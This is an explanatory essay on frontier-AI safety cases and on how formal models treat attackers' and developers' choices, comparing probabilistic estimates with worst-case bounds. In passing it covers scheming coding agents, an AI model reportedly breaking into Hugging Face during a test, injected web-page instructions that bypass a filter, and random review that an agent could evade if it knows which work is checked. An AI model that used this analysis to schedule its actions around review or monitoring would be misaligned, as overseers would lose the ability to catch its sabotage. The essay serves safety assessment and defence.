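# Attackers' and developers' choices in AI safety cases: when to use probabilities and when to assume the worst case

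## What does a safety case claim, and whose choices does it depend on?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers write one so that someone else, usually a regulator or senior manager, can check the reasoning before the system goes into service and keep checking it afterwards. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal method to the British nuclear industry in 1965. The method has since spread to cars, health care and high-rise buildings, and in the last few years researchers have tried to apply it to frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models.

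An AI system can do serious harm through events that nobody chooses, such as a filter missing a dangerous request, or through people's decisions, such as when someone attacks or the developer switches off a safeguard to save money. A safety case usually has to cover both, but analysts disagree about how to treat the decisions. Some assign them probabilities, as insurers do for burglary. Others assume that people will choose the most harmful option available to them. The two approaches can give very different figures for the same system, so readers need to know which one was used.

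AI developers in 2026 have adopted the form of the safety case more than its rigour. Several have voluntarily published frameworks for evaluating and controlling their most advanced models (*International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) goes further, setting out numbered claims with a core argument. But OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, still calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star".

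### The parts, and an example

A safety case makes a top-level claim, a statement about the system that could be true or false. An argument breaks this claim into smaller claims and explains why together they establish it. The lowest-level claims are supported by evidence, such as test results, records and measurements. A defeater is an objection that, if correct, would undo one of these steps. A good case lists its own defeaters, including any that remain unanswered.

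*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) contains such a case for RobotCorp, a fictional company whose robots share a workspace with people. RobotCorp wants an AI coding agent to write the robots' software. One of the smaller claims is that several automated tools, which find faults in different ways, check the agent's code in an environment that the agent cannot alter. The evidence, still to be gathered, would include a measurement of whether the tools miss the same faults, and repeated attacks by a red team (people paid to attack a system to find its weaknesses before others do). The defeater is that the tools were chosen to be diverse but have not been shown to be. If they share a blind spot, using all of them catches no more of the faults in it than using one would.

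The case is unfinished. It is written for an imagined manager who must decide whether to pay for more safety work. The decision to deploy would come later.

The top claim is that the probability of the agent causing unacceptable harm over the next three months is below 1 in 10,000. Unacceptable harm means a loss of more than $10 million, any death, or more than one casualty, counted over the lifetime of the products that the agent helped to build. The claim therefore covers harm well after the three months end, because a robot may stay in a factory for years, and what people decide to do with it in that time can count too.

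Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues then divide the 1 in 10,000 among the causes of harm:

| Claim | Allocation | State of the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable harm from any cause | below 1 in 10,000 | divided by whether a person acted with malice |
| Harm with human malice | below 1 in 20,000 | handed to a separate misuse case |
| Harm without human malice | below 1 in 20,000 | divided into mistakes and scheming |
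| Harm from mistakes | below 1 in 40,000 | handed to a separate case |
| Harm from the agent's scheming (covertly pursuing aims RobotCorp does not share) | below 1 in 40,000 | partly worked out |

The arithmetic is simple addition:

P(harm) ≤ P(harm with malice) + P(harm without malice) < 1/20,000 + 1/20,000 = 1/10,000

The case justifies this with a rule that every scenario goes to exactly one branch, with mixed scenarios going to the branch of their dominant cause. Strictly, the sum needs each scenario to be in at least one branch, because counting a scenario twice would only make the total too cautious. The dangerous error is to leave a scenario out of both, which can easily happen when different teams write the two halves. Suppose an outsider hides instructions in a document, and an agent that was already inclined to sabotage acts on them. The misuse team may file this under scheming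 while the scheming team files it under misuse. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues list as a defeater that nobody has yet tried the rule on mixed scenarios.

### A number with no attacker behind it

The malice half of the claim has a limit of 1 in 20,000 but no supporting argument. The separate misuse case does not exist, because the project left it out of scope. There is therefore no attacker class, meaning no stated limits on the attackers' skill, money, time and knowledge, and no list of what they might try. It is also unclear whether the 1 in 20,000 is an average over everyone who might or might not attack, or holds against the most damaging of them. The case's own list of defeaters includes the complaint that the top figure of 1 in 10,000 has no derivation.

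Engineers often set a budget before they design the parts that must meet it. For most parts this does no harm, because a limit on how often a valve may stick, for example, means the same thing before and after the valve is designed. But a limit on harm from malice has no fixed meaning until someone decides how to treat the attacker's decision. Suppose a determined attacker would get past RobotCorp's defences with probability 1 in 500 over the three months. If the misuse case may count the probability that anyone attacks at all, the claim holds as long as that probability is below 1 in 40, since 1/40 × 1/500 = 1/20,000, the target. If the case must take the attack as given, the same defences miss the target by a factor of forty. RobotCorp can't tell which defences to buy until someone chooses between these two readings.

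The probability inside a claim can be confused with confidence in the claim. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, explain the difference with a weather forecaster who predicts sun and whose predictions of sun come true 19 times in 20. The 95% describes how reliable the forecasts are, not the weather. In a fragment of a case about cyber misuse with only seven components, they found that 95% confidence in the whole required about 99.3% confidence in each component (0.993⁷ ≈ 0.95).

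If a manager held RobotCorp's malice claim with 95% confidence, the remaining 5% doubt would be a thousand times larger than the 1 in 20,000 figure in the claim. A developer who is unsure how attackers will behave can either weaken the claim or keep it strong and admit to less confidence in it. Both are legitimate, but readers need to know which the developer did. Nobody has assessed the confidence in RobotCorp's claim.

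### Whose choices matter

A misuser decides whether to attack, with what aim, whether to use this AI system or some other tool, and how many times to try. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of a hundred attempts succeeds is nearly 10%. A test that measures the success rate per attempt therefore leaves out the number of attempts, which the misuser controls.

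The developer also has to make decisions for as long as the system runs. (In RobotCorp's case, "developer" covers both the company deploying the agent and the one that trained the model.) The RobotCorp case includes a condition that any change to the model version, the software around it or its permissions triggers a new validation, and that until the agent passes, it may propose code but not merge it into the product. This condition depends on employees following it, perhaps close to a delivery date, even though it is worded like a technical property of the system.

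In 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not running its monitoring on that model because, according to its chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI has since made a new form of monitoring compulsory for its most capable training runs, and this monitoring takes roughly 20% extra computing. A safety case that relies on it also relies on future managers continuing to pay for it. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI writes down the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a model's risks may stop holding. Its own decision to cut back a safeguard seems to belong among those conditions.

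Where an AI system can plan around the people overseeing it, its own selection of actions belongs on the list too.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024), an early proposal for AI safety cases, treats different people's choices differently. It defines a safety case as a rationale that the probability of catastrophe during a deployment window is below some threshold, such as 0.1%. The developer justifies assumptions about the setting, for example that companies allowed to fine-tune the model will follow the terms of service. But in "control arguments", which rest on measures that restrain the system, the paper assumes that some users and models pursue their best strategy for causing a catastrophe. A single probability can therefore depend on assuming both that business customers comply and that adversaries choose their best strategy. There may be good reasons for treating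 the two groups differently, but the developer has to give them.

### A worn part and a burglar

A worn part fails by chance. An engineer can run a thousand bearings of the same make until they seize, then use the proportion that fail within a year as the probability that the next one will. The estimate may be off, since the factory may be dustier than the test bench. But a bearing cannot choose to fail where the guard is weakest or when the inspector is away.

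Burglars respond to what householders do. If the front door gets a better lock, a burglar who would have come that way may try the back. Last year's burglary figures reflect how burglars behaved with the old locks, so improving the locks can make the figures out of date. An insurer with a hundred thousand policies can still use them to price burglary quite well, because it cares about the total and most burglars know nothing about any particular house. The same figures are much less useful to the owner of one famous painting.

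Analysts can treat some human behaviour as chance rather than choice. A tired reviewer who overlooks a fault in some code is not trying to let it through, so an analyst can reasonably treat the lapse as chance, with a rate taken from trials. The burglar differs in having an aim and some knowledge of the defences. Engineers have traditionally dealt with chance and choice separately. Feakins and colleagues point out that safety cases and security cases developed as separate fields, despite efforts to join them. RobotCorp's split between harm with and without malice follows the same division.

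### Three senses of "unmodelled"

An analyst who calls a choice "unmodelled" may mean one of three things. A hypothetical house alarm illustrates the difference. It misses 1% of burglars who come through the front door and 40% of those who come through the back.

**A model can list options without giving their probabilities.** Here it includes both doors and the probability that the alarm fails at each, but not how often burglars use each door. The probability of a missed burglary can then be anywhere from 1% to 40%, and the upper end is a worst-case bound. Computer scientists call this kind of choice nondeterministic, and they call a rule that settles it, such as "always take the back door", a scheduler.

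An average failure rate can hide its dependence on attackers' choices. Suppose a burglar alarm misses 1% of burglars who come through the front door and 40% of those who come through the back. If 90 of the last hundred burglars used the front and 10 used the back, the average miss rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 40% = 4.9%, and the alarm's maker advertises that it misses about one burglar in twenty. If burglars learn about the back door and all start using it, the rate rises to 40% without any change in the alarm. Failure rates from AI tests can hide a choice in the same way, because they depend on which attacks the testers decided to try. Clymer and colleagues warn that evaluators may put less effort into finding jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to break its rules, than users collectively do after release.

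**The model may omit an option altogether.** The house has a skylight that nobody wired. Neither the 4.9% nor the 40% accounts for a burglar coming in through it. Assuming the worst case doesn't help, because that means only the worst of the options listed. Clymer and colleagues identify this problem in red-teaming. The red team is unlikely to think of every strategy, so the developer has to argue that the team is good enough at finding them compared with the real attackers.

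RobotCorp's malice claim is unmodelled in this last sense. It lists no options for the attacker, and the 1 in 20,000 figure is not an average over the attacker's possible choices, though a hurried reader could mistake it for one. The safety case covers the company's own staff slightly more fully. RobotCorp plans to keep the agent away from the safety case and the review process, and one listed defeater is that this is so far only a policy, which an employee could break without anyone noticing. The case assigns no probability to that. For the rule that the agent must be validated again after every change, it doesn't list the possibility that somebody skips the check.

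## How do formal models keep chance apart from choice?

RobotCorp's claim about malice doesn't list anything an attacker might do. The models below make that omission harder, because the analyst has to write down either a probability or a list of options at every point where events can branch. These models are all decades older than today's AI agents.

### Chance alone

The simplest model is the Markov chain. It has a set of states, including a start state, and each state has probabilities of moving to other states that add up to 1. The next step depends only on the current state. If something from the past matters, such as how many attempts somebody has already made, the analyst has to include it in the state.

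*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) uses a Markov chain to model a robot that patrols a site and measures radiation. Each state records the battery's charge, from 0 to 100, and whether the robot is in patrol, caution or emergency retrieval. Each movement drains the battery. A critical radiation reading puts the robot into emergency retrieval, where it halts until someone fetches it. The analyst supplies the probability that the robot enters a forbidden zone and the rate of radiation events, and a program can then calculate the probability of any later state.

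This model doesn't represent anyone's choices. If the robot entered the forbidden zone because someone had tampered with its map, the chain would still assign a single probability to entering the zone, averaged over cases with and without tampering.

### Choice, then chance

A Markov decision process represents choice separately from chance. In each state, someone chooses one of the available actions, and chance then determines the next state. The model gives P(s, a, s′), the probability of arriving in state s′ after action a in state s. For each available action, these probabilities add up to 1. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking as an Oracle* (Gross, 2026) gives the example of a slippery grid, on which an agent that chooses "right" reaches the intended square with probability 0.8 and otherwise drifts to a neighbouring one. The model includes the 0.8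 but not how often the agent chooses "right".

Segala and Lynch (1994) used a slightly more general model, the probabilistic automaton, in *Probabilistic Simulations for Probabilistic Processes*. In a Markov decision process, the action determines the probabilities, whereas in a probabilistic automaton the same action can lead to several different sets of probabilities, and nothing in the model determines which applies. For example, an uploaded document might meet the old version of a filter or the new one, depending on which server answers. Markov chains and Markov decision processes are both special cases, as Stoelinga explains in *An introduction to probabilistic automata*. A Markov chain is a probabilistic automaton in which every state offers only one option.

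*Modeling and Verification of Randomized Distributed Real-Time Systems* (Segala, 1995) gives as its first principle that a formal model should clearly separate probability from nondeterminism. If either Alice or Bob may flip a coin, who flips it is a nondeterministic choice, and how it lands is chance. The need for this distinction came from programs that use random numbers and run on several computers at once. The random numbers have known odds, but nobody knows which computer will finish its step first, and the order can determine whether the program works.

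### Schedulers

Timmer, Stoelinga and van de Pol (2010), in *Confluence Reduction for Probabilistic Systems*, define a scheduler, the rule that settles a model's nondeterministic choices, as a function that takes everything that has happened so far and returns a probability for each option now open, including the option of stopping. A scheduler can therefore remember, toss coins and give up. (Analysts sometimes limit what it may see, which is the subject of the next section.)

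Once someone fixes a scheduler, every branch in the model has a number on it, and the model is a Markov chain again. The probability of any sequence of events is then a product, built up one step at a time:

P(history, then s′) = P(history) × P(scheduler takes this option) × P(this option leads to s′)

Other fields call a scheduler a policy or a strategy. Segala also uses "adversary", because a proof that a program works treats the scheduler as a malicious being trying to make the program fail. In 1995 the word was mostly a metaphor for bad timing, but in a safety case the adversary may be a person.

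### Two routes past a filter

In this example, a filter checks requests before they reach an AI system. A harmful request can arrive as typed text (route A) or in an uploaded document (route B). The filter misses a harmful request with probability 0.02 on route A and 0.10 on route B. In the company's logs, 95% of past attempts used route A. For simplicity, every miss counts as harm.

As a Markov decision process, this has a start state with two actions. Action A leads to harm with probability 0.02 and to "blocked" with probability 0.98. Action B leads to harm with probability 0.10 and to "blocked" with probability 0.90. The logs are not part of the model, but they suggest a scheduler, one that picks A 95% of the time at random:

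0.95 × 0.02 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.024

The scheduler "always B" gives 0.10. No scheduler gives more, because choosing between the routes at random gives a weighted average of 0.02 and 0.10. The same model therefore gives both the average and the worst case. The average is the result for the scheduler that imitates the logs, and the worst case is an upper limit for all schedulers.

Now give the attacker a second try after a block, and assume that the filter's misses are independent. The easiest way to find the worst case is to work backwards from the end. With one try left, the best the attacker can do is 0.10, by route B. With two tries left, the attacker compares:

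- A first: 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.10 = 0.118
- B first: 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.10 = 0.19

The worst case with two tries is therefore 0.19. An attacker who picks routes as the logs suggest succeeds with probability 1 − 0.976², or about 0.047. More tries widen the gap at first:

| Tries | Always route A | Routes as in the logs | Always route B (worst case) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.020 | 0.024 | 0.100 |
| 2 | 0.040 | 0.047 | 0.190 |
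| 5 | 0.096 | 0.114 | 0.410 |
| 10 | 0.183 | 0.216 | 0.651 |
| 50 | 0.636 | 0.703 | 0.995 |

With unlimited tries, the worst case and every other column approach 1, since anybody who never gives up eventually gets through. A worst-case figure is of little use until the model limits the number of tries, and that limit needs a justification. If the company bans an account after five blocked requests, the worst case for that account is 0.41. An attacker who can open a second account has ten tries, and the figure rises to 0.65.

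The ban is also a decision, made by the company. An analyst can write it into the model as a fixed rule, but the 0.41 then depends on employees following that rule. If the analyst leaves the decision open, the model's only scheduler determines the company's choices as well as the attacker's. The maximum then goes back to 1, because the company might never ban anyone. Few claims hold when the defender behaves as badly as the model allows, but those that do are very strong.

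### How a computer finds the worst case

Trying every scheduler is hopeless for all but the smallest models. With twenty states and two actions in each, there are already more than a million ways to assign one action to each state, before counting schedulers that remember or toss coins. Programs use the backward calculation instead. Write V(s) for the highest probability of ever reaching harm from state s. Then

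V(s) = 1 if s is a harmful state

V(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) × V(s′) otherwise

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. The program starts with 1 for the harmful states and 0 everywhere else, applies the second line to every state, and repeats until the numbers settle. Replacing "max" with "min" gives the lowest probability. For the filter that is 0, since the attacker may decide not to try. Minimum probabilities are more useful for events that the developer wants, as in "the filter blocks any single harmful request with probability at least 0.90, whichever route it takes".

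The calculation approaches the maximum from below, so stopping too early makes the system look safer than it is. For the filter with unlimited tries, successive rounds give 0.10, 0.19, 0.271 and so on, reaching only 0.651 after ten rounds, though the right answer is 1. PRISM, a widely used checker, can avoid this error by approaching the answer from above as well as below. In *Reusable LLM-Based Plans with Probabilistic Guarantees for Self-Adaptive Systems*, Arya, Mora and colleagues (2026) use PRISM this way and accept a controller only if the less favourable bound meets the requirement.

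For a plain question such as "how likely is harm?", the worst scheduler needs neither memory nor randomness, because it has one best action in each state, however it got there. This isn't true of conditional questions such as "how likely is it that someone got through, given that no alarm went off?". *Quantitative Analysis of Information Leakage in Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems* (Andrés, 2011) shows that the worst scheduler for such a question may have to remember what has happened, because its best choice on one branch can depend on what it does on another. This makes the calculation much slower. Safety cases often contain conditional claims, such as the probability of harm given that monitoring found nothing, so the simple method may not cover them.

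### What "at most p under every scheduler" asserts

Segala states such a claim as a property holding with at least a given probability "no matter how the scheduler acts". For harm, the claim is that the probability of harm is at most p under every scheduler. This bound covers careless attackers, experts and any mixture of the two, so a company that can defend it doesn't need to know which kind it will face.

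The claim applies to one run of the model. If a run represents a single attempt on the filter, a hundred of a thousand attackers could succeed even with a worst case of 0.10. RobotCorp's limit covers harm over three months of use, so in a model used to support that limit, each run would need to include every attempt by every attacker in those months.

The claim also depends on the model's probabilities being correct. If the filter really misses 0.15 of harmful documents on route B, the bound of 0.10 is wrong, no matter how carefully the program searched the schedulers.

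Calculating the maximum is safer than guessing which behaviour is worst. Segala warns against arguments that begin "now the worst thing that can happen is the following", because designers tend to consider only the worst cases they can think of. Two published algorithms had errors of this kind. Aggarwal found one in an algorithm he had designed with Kutten, and Segala and colleagues found the other in the timing analysis of an algorithm by Pnueli and Zuck. In both cases the authors had overlooked bad behaviour that the algorithm, as written, allowed.

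Even an exact maximum leaves out any option that nobody listed, like the skylight in the burglar example. Suppose the company's AI system also reads web pages, and harmful instructions on those pages never pass through the filter (route C). An attacker who uses route C succeeds every time, but neither the 0.024 nor the 0.10 includes it. If the logs record only what the filter examines, they will show no attempts by route C, even if attackers use it more than either of the other two routes.

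Adding route C to the model raises the worst case from 0.10 to 1. A new option for the attacker can never lower the worst case, so a model that omits an option may understate how bad the worst case is. The average could go up or down, depending on which routes the attackers gave up to use the new one.

### Other reasons to leave a choice open

An open choice need not belong to an enemy. Stoelinga quotes the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who put nondeterminism down to a decision "to ignore the factors which influence the selection". An analyst may have several reasons for ignoring them:

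- **Order of events.** A monitor raises an alert while an AI agent is merging code into a product. The analyst doesn't know which will finish first and wants the system to be safe either way.
- **Surroundings.** RobotCorp can't dictate how a customer will lay out a factory floor, so a model can allow for any of the layouts that the manual permits.
- **Design.** The company hasn't yet chosen between two suppliers of a filter. A claim that holds for both leaves it free to choose later.
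- **Missing figures.** Stoelinga has a communication channel that loses a message with probability 1/200 or 1/100, and nobody knows which. Because a scheduler can toss coins, the model also covers everything in between. A later section takes up such ranges of probabilities.

These can all occur in one model, alongside an attacker's choices, and the mathematics treats them all the same way. Readers of a safety case need to tell them apart because the worst case means something different for each. For the two filters, the worst case is the weaker product, which the company can decline to buy. For the race between the monitor and the merge, it is bad luck with unknown odds, though measuring a few thousand races might allow the model to treat it as chance. For an attacker's choice, it is an outcome that someone may be trying to bring about.

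Treating options without probabilities as equally likely adds a fairly strong assumption about probability. For the filter, it would mean that half the attempts take each route, giving a figure of (0.02 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.06. It implies that over many attempts the split will settle near half and half, as it does with a fair coin. Stoelinga points out that a nondeterministic choice doesn't imply this. The attackers could all use route A for a year and then all switch to route B.

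The figure also depends on how the analyst lists the routes. If the analyst splits route B into "PDF" and "spreadsheet", each with the same miss rate of 0.10, and treats the three options as equally likely, the figure rises from 0.06 to 0.073, even though the filter and the attackers haven't changed. The worst case stays at 0.10 however finely the analyst divides the routes.

### How far has this reached AI agents?

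Researchers in 2025 and 2026 applied these models to agents built on large language models (LLMs), mostly in small artificial worlds. The LLM usually replaces the scheduler. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025) describe the current state to the LLM in words, ask it for an action, and add to the formal model only the states that this action can lead to. They repeat this for each new state until no more appear. A fixed random seed makes the LLM give the same answer whenever it gets the same description. Its answers settle every open choice and leave a Markov chain, in which a checker called Storm can calculate the exact probability of harm.

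They tested five small open models in three toy worlds. In one, a taxi has to avoid running out of fuel. Three of the models ran out with probability 1 and the other two with probability 0. The taxi's world was the same each time, so its minimum and maximum probabilities of harm must be 0 and 1, and the results differed only because different models chose the taxi's actions. In another, an agent crosses a frozen lake on which it slips sideways two times in three. Four models fell into the water with probability between 0.96 and 0.98, compared with 0.18 for a conventional agent trained by trial and error. The fifth, Mistral 7B, never fell in because it never got near the goal. It could reach only four states, and the shortest path from corner to corner of the four-by-four grid takes seven squares.

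The models are far behind those of late 2026, so their scores are of little interest now. The method still shows that fixing the language model, prompt and seed gives an exact answer for that combination but no bound for any other. A new version of the model is a new scheduler, which is a good reason for RobotCorp's rule that any change to the agent triggers a new validation. The method also requires an agent that decides from the current state alone and a world small enough to write out in full.

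Other work learns the chain from records of what agents did. *ProbGuard* (2025), a monitoring system, reduces each recorded run to a series of abstract states defined by the conditions that matter for safety. It counts the moves between states and keeps sampling until, with a chosen level of confidence, its estimates are within a chosen distance of the true probabilities for the process that produced the records. If the records come from ordinary use, the guarantee therefore covers only ordinary use.

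In the filter example, if the abstract states don't separate route A from route B, the learned chain will settle on 0.024, and more data will only make the analyst more confident in that figure. If the states do separate the routes, the analyst can discard the 95% and 5%, keep the two miss rates, and calculate the worst case from those. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (2025) uses a Markov chain to model the text that a language model produces, and a chain of that kind does not represent the person who chose the prompt.

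Arya and colleagues come closer to a worst case. They have a language model write a short list of rules for a controller, such as "take any move that brings you closer to the goal and can't slip into the obstacle's path". A rule may allow several actions, and PRISM checks the requirements against the worst of them. If a list passes, every controller that follows it also meets the requirements, including one that uses memory or chooses at random. One list failed on a new map because its worst-case probability of visiting two goals in the right order was 0.793, below the required 0.8. The language model wrote another list, which reached 0.822.

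For the main tests, each rule was narrowed to a single preferred action, which leaves very little undecided. The rule lists written by Claude Haiku 5.5 met all the requirements on 91% of unseen random maps and 89% of maps built to set patterns, against 77% and 60% for controllers trained by trial and error. In a version of Pac-Man, where the chance of being caught had to stay at or below 0.56, no controller of any kind passed on the long test games. That limit was severe, since even the best possible play would have met it by only 0.009 at the shorter of the two test lengths.

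These worlds contain almost no adversaries. The obstacle on the maps follows a fixed patrol and Pac-Man's ghosts move at random, so the analysts model both as chance. A ghost that hunted Pac-Man would be making choices, and the 0.56 wouldn't apply to it.

The exception is a test based on a Mars rover, in which a controller must never let two users have communication and driving at the same time. The language model's rules act as the attacker, choosing both the users' moves and the controller's answers to bring about the forbidden result. To pass, the rules had to do this with at least 95% of the highest probability that any scheduler could achieve. The rules from all three language models in the study passed on every test. A safety case could use the attack's success probability as a lower bound on the worst case, as it would a successful red team's result, and the calculated maximum as an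 upper bound, at least within the model.

There are far fewer results outside such worlds. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies on specifying, checking and enforcing the safety of LLM agents, found through searches in May 2026. They conclude that no system yet gives formally grounded guarantees for an agent's plan across a whole task. Monitoring during use is the most mature method, but its guarantees cover only single steps or short stretches.

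One study in the review tested agents that carry out transactions with software tools, and blocked 94% of their unsafe actions. In most settings the agents still completed fewer than 5% of their tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes, much as in the two-route example. This is only one study, and Dantas and colleagues give most of the field's main findings their lowest grade for certainty. But the result is what one would expect when a developer measures a block rate against one set of choices and the agent can make others.

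Writing the formal model correctly is also difficult. On one benchmark, when language models translated plain-language descriptions into a formal planning language, only 25% to 34% of the translations kept the right meaning. If the translation is wrong, a checker will still return an exact answer, but for a different system from the one to be deployed.

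## How much may the modelled attacker know when it chooses?

The worst-case calculation for the filter used the most harmful action in each state, which assumes that the attacker knows the system's state. This assumption hardly matters for the filter, because nothing about it is secret, but other defences depend on secrecy. Reviewing a random tenth of an AI agent's work, for example, catches nothing if the agent can tell in advance which tenth will be reviewed. A worst-case figure for such a defence means little until the analyst specifies what the attacker can see.

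### Two doors and one guard

A building has two doors and one guard, who can watch only one door at a time. An intruder who gets in through door 1 causes a loss of $1 million, and one who gets in through door 2 causes a loss of $3 million. If the intruder tries the guarded door, there is no loss.

Each evening the guard draws one of four cards. One card sends the guard to door 1, and the other three to door 2. The intruder knows about the cards but has to choose a door without seeing where the guard is. The expected loss, meaning the average over many evenings, is then:

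- intruder tries door 1: 3/4 × 1 = 0.75
- intruder tries door 2: 1/4 × 3 = 0.75

The guard can't improve on this. Standing at door 1 more than one evening in four raises the loss through door 2 above 0.75, and standing there less often does the same for door 1.

Now suppose the intruder can see where the guard stands and then go to the other door. With the same cards, the expected loss is 1/4 × 3 + 3/4 × 1 = 1.5, twice the earlier figure. If the guard stands at door 1 with probability g, the expected loss is 3g + (1 − g) = 1 + 2g. This is smallest when g is 0, so the guard should ignore the cards and always stand at door 2, for a loss of 1.

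| What each side sees before choosing | Guard's best plan | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder sees where the guard is | always door 2 | 1 |
| Neither sees the other's choice | door 1 with probability 1/4 | 0.75 |
| Guard sees which door the intruder is heading for | go to the same door | 0 |

The doors, the costs and the intruder's aim of doing as much damage as possible are the same in every row. The rows differ only in who can see what before moving.

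Secret cards help because a guard with a fixed routine loses at least 1 once an intruder has worked out the routine. They help less if the intruder sometimes learns the guard's position. Suppose the intruder sees it with probability s and otherwise has to guess. The expected loss with the cards is then 0.75(1 − s) + 1.5s = 0.75 + 0.75s, which reaches 1 when s is 1/3. If s is higher than that, always standing at door 2 is better.

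In a Markov decision process, the analyst can use the order of events to represent what the intruder sees. If the card comes first, the intruder chooses in a state that already includes the guard's position, and the backward calculation gives 1.5 for the card plan. If the intruder chooses first, the calculation gives 0.75. This works for a single choice, but if the attacker makes several choices and learns part of the secret in between, the analyst needs a model that records what the attacker has observed.

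### The minimax theorem

Let q be the probability that the intruder tries door 1. With neither side seeing the other's choice, the expected loss is

L(g, q) = q(1 − g) + 3(1 − q)g

If the guard commits to a value of g and the intruder then picks the best reply, the guard's best result is 0.75, as above. The reverse order would seem to favour the guard, who now learns q before picking g. But an intruder who tries door 1 with probability 3/4 loses nothing by revealing it. Standing at door 1 then costs the guard 1/4 × 3 = 0.75, and standing at door 2 costs 3/4 × 1 = 0.75. In symbols,

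min over g of max over q of L(g, q) = max over q of min over g of L(g, q) = 0.75

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player game in which one player's loss is the other's gain has a value if the players may choose at random (see MathWorld's *Minimax Theorem*). The value is both the lowest average loss one player can guarantee and the highest average gain the other can guarantee. According to *Zero-Sum Two-Person Games*, Émile Borel had suspected that some games would have no value even with random choices. Many games have no value if random choices are not allowed. In the two-door game, for example, the worst case for a guard who must commit to one door is a loss of 1, while the worst case for an intruder who must commit to one door is a gain of 0.

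The theorem implies that the guard can safely reveal the plan if it is the best one, but it doesn't make it safe to reveal the result of the draw. The guard still loses only 0.75 if the intruder knows the odds of drawing each card, but the loss rises to 1.5 if the intruder also knows which card was drawn.

The guard's odds of choosing each door are best against an intruder who knows those odds. The forum post *Why you should minimax in two-player zero-sum games* similarly bases its argument for the minimax plan on the opponent having accurate beliefs about the strategy in use. If the intruder wrongly believed that the guard never left door 2, the guard could wait at door 1 every evening and lose nothing.

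### The least favourable distribution

The intruder's split, 3/4 on door 1 and 1/4 on door 2, is the least favourable distribution for the guard, meaning that the guard's best reply to it loses more than the best reply to any other split. An analyst who believed that intruders split this way and minimised the average loss would report 0.75, and so would an analyst who put no probabilities on the intruder and assumed the worst. The second analyst could therefore be seen as using a probability implicitly.

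The figures agree, so a reader can ask anyone who reports a worst case which distribution would produce it. If the reader finds that distribution absurd, they have a reason to think the worst-case figure is too cautious.

The 3/4 on door 1 is calculated from the two losses, without any evidence about intruders, so it isn't a forecast. If the loss through door 2 rises from 3 to 9, the least favourable split moves to 9/10 on door 1. This shift makes sense only as a reply to a guard who now stands at door 2 nine evenings in ten. As a prediction it would be odd, because the intruder tries door 2 less often after it has become more tempting.

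The two analysts may also choose different plans. If the intruder follows the 3/4 split, every plan has an expected loss of 0.75, so the analyst who believes in the split has no reason to use the cards and might post the guard permanently at door 1. If that belief is wrong and the intruder uses door 2, the loss is 3. Only the card plan keeps the expected loss at 0.75 whatever the intruder does, and it requires no belief about how intruders choose.

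The least favourable distribution also depends on what the intruder sees. If the intruder can see the guard, the worst-case loss is 1. No fixed split between the doors gives a loss that high, because the guard can keep the loss to 0.75 or less against any such split. The distribution therefore has to be over rules for choosing a door, and it puts all its weight on the rule "go where the guard isn't".

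Safety cases usually assess a defence that the developer has already chosen, so the distribution puts probability 1 on the attacker's most harmful option, such as route B in the filter example. The analyst need not believe that attackers always use route B. The worst-case calculation removes the need to estimate probabilities for the attacker's choice, but the analyst still needs the other probabilities, such as the filter's miss rates and the odds on the guard's cards.

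### Schedulers that read hidden coins

Computer scientists encountered the problem of modelled attackers who know too much in proofs about security protocols, which are rules for exchanging messages safely. By default, a scheduler (the rule that settles a model's open choices) can depend on the whole history of a run, including the results of the participants' private coin flips.

Sometimes a system passes even this test. In *Probabilistic asynchronous π-calculus*, Herescu and Palamidessi proved that their method for electing a leader among identical computers succeeds with probability 1 under every scheduler, even though the schedulers can see all past random choices. A scheduler can always ignore what it sees, so the proof also covers every attacker who sees less, and nobody needs to argue about what the attacker knows.

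Privacy protocols can fail the same test even when they are sound. The standard example is David Chaum's dining cryptographers. Three cryptographers learn that someone has paid for their dinner. They want to find out whether it was an outsider or one of them, without revealing which of them it was. Each pair flips a coin that the third person can't see. Each cryptographer then announces whether the two coins they saw were the same or different, except that a cryptographer who paid says the opposite. An odd number of "different" answers means that one of the three paid. In that case four patterns of answers are possible, and each has probability 1/4 whoever paid, so the answers don't identify the payer.

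*Probabilistic Anonymity and Admissible Schedulers* (Garcia, van Rossum and Sokolova, 2007) shows that this protocol is not anonymous if the analyst allows every scheduler. The model leaves open the order in which the cryptographers speak. If the scheduler's choices can depend on who paid, it can make that person speak last, and the order then reveals the payer. A real eavesdropper couldn't arrange this order without already knowing who paid.

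*Making Random Choices Invisible to the Scheduler* (Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2007) gives a smaller example with numbers. A program receives either 0 or 1 and flips a fair coin to decide which one to accept. The scheduler decides which number arrives. If the program flips the coin after the number arrives, it accepts with probability at most 1/2. If it flips the coin beforehand, the scheduler can look at the coin and send the matching number, so the maximum rises to 1. The two programs should be equivalent to anyone who can't see the coin.

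This makes it harder to analyse a large system in parts. Two components may look the same from outside, but a scheduler that can see inside them may tell them apart once they are connected to something else. Lynch (2025), in *Building a Theory of Distributed Systems*, concludes that avoiding the problem seems to require limiting the scheduler's power.

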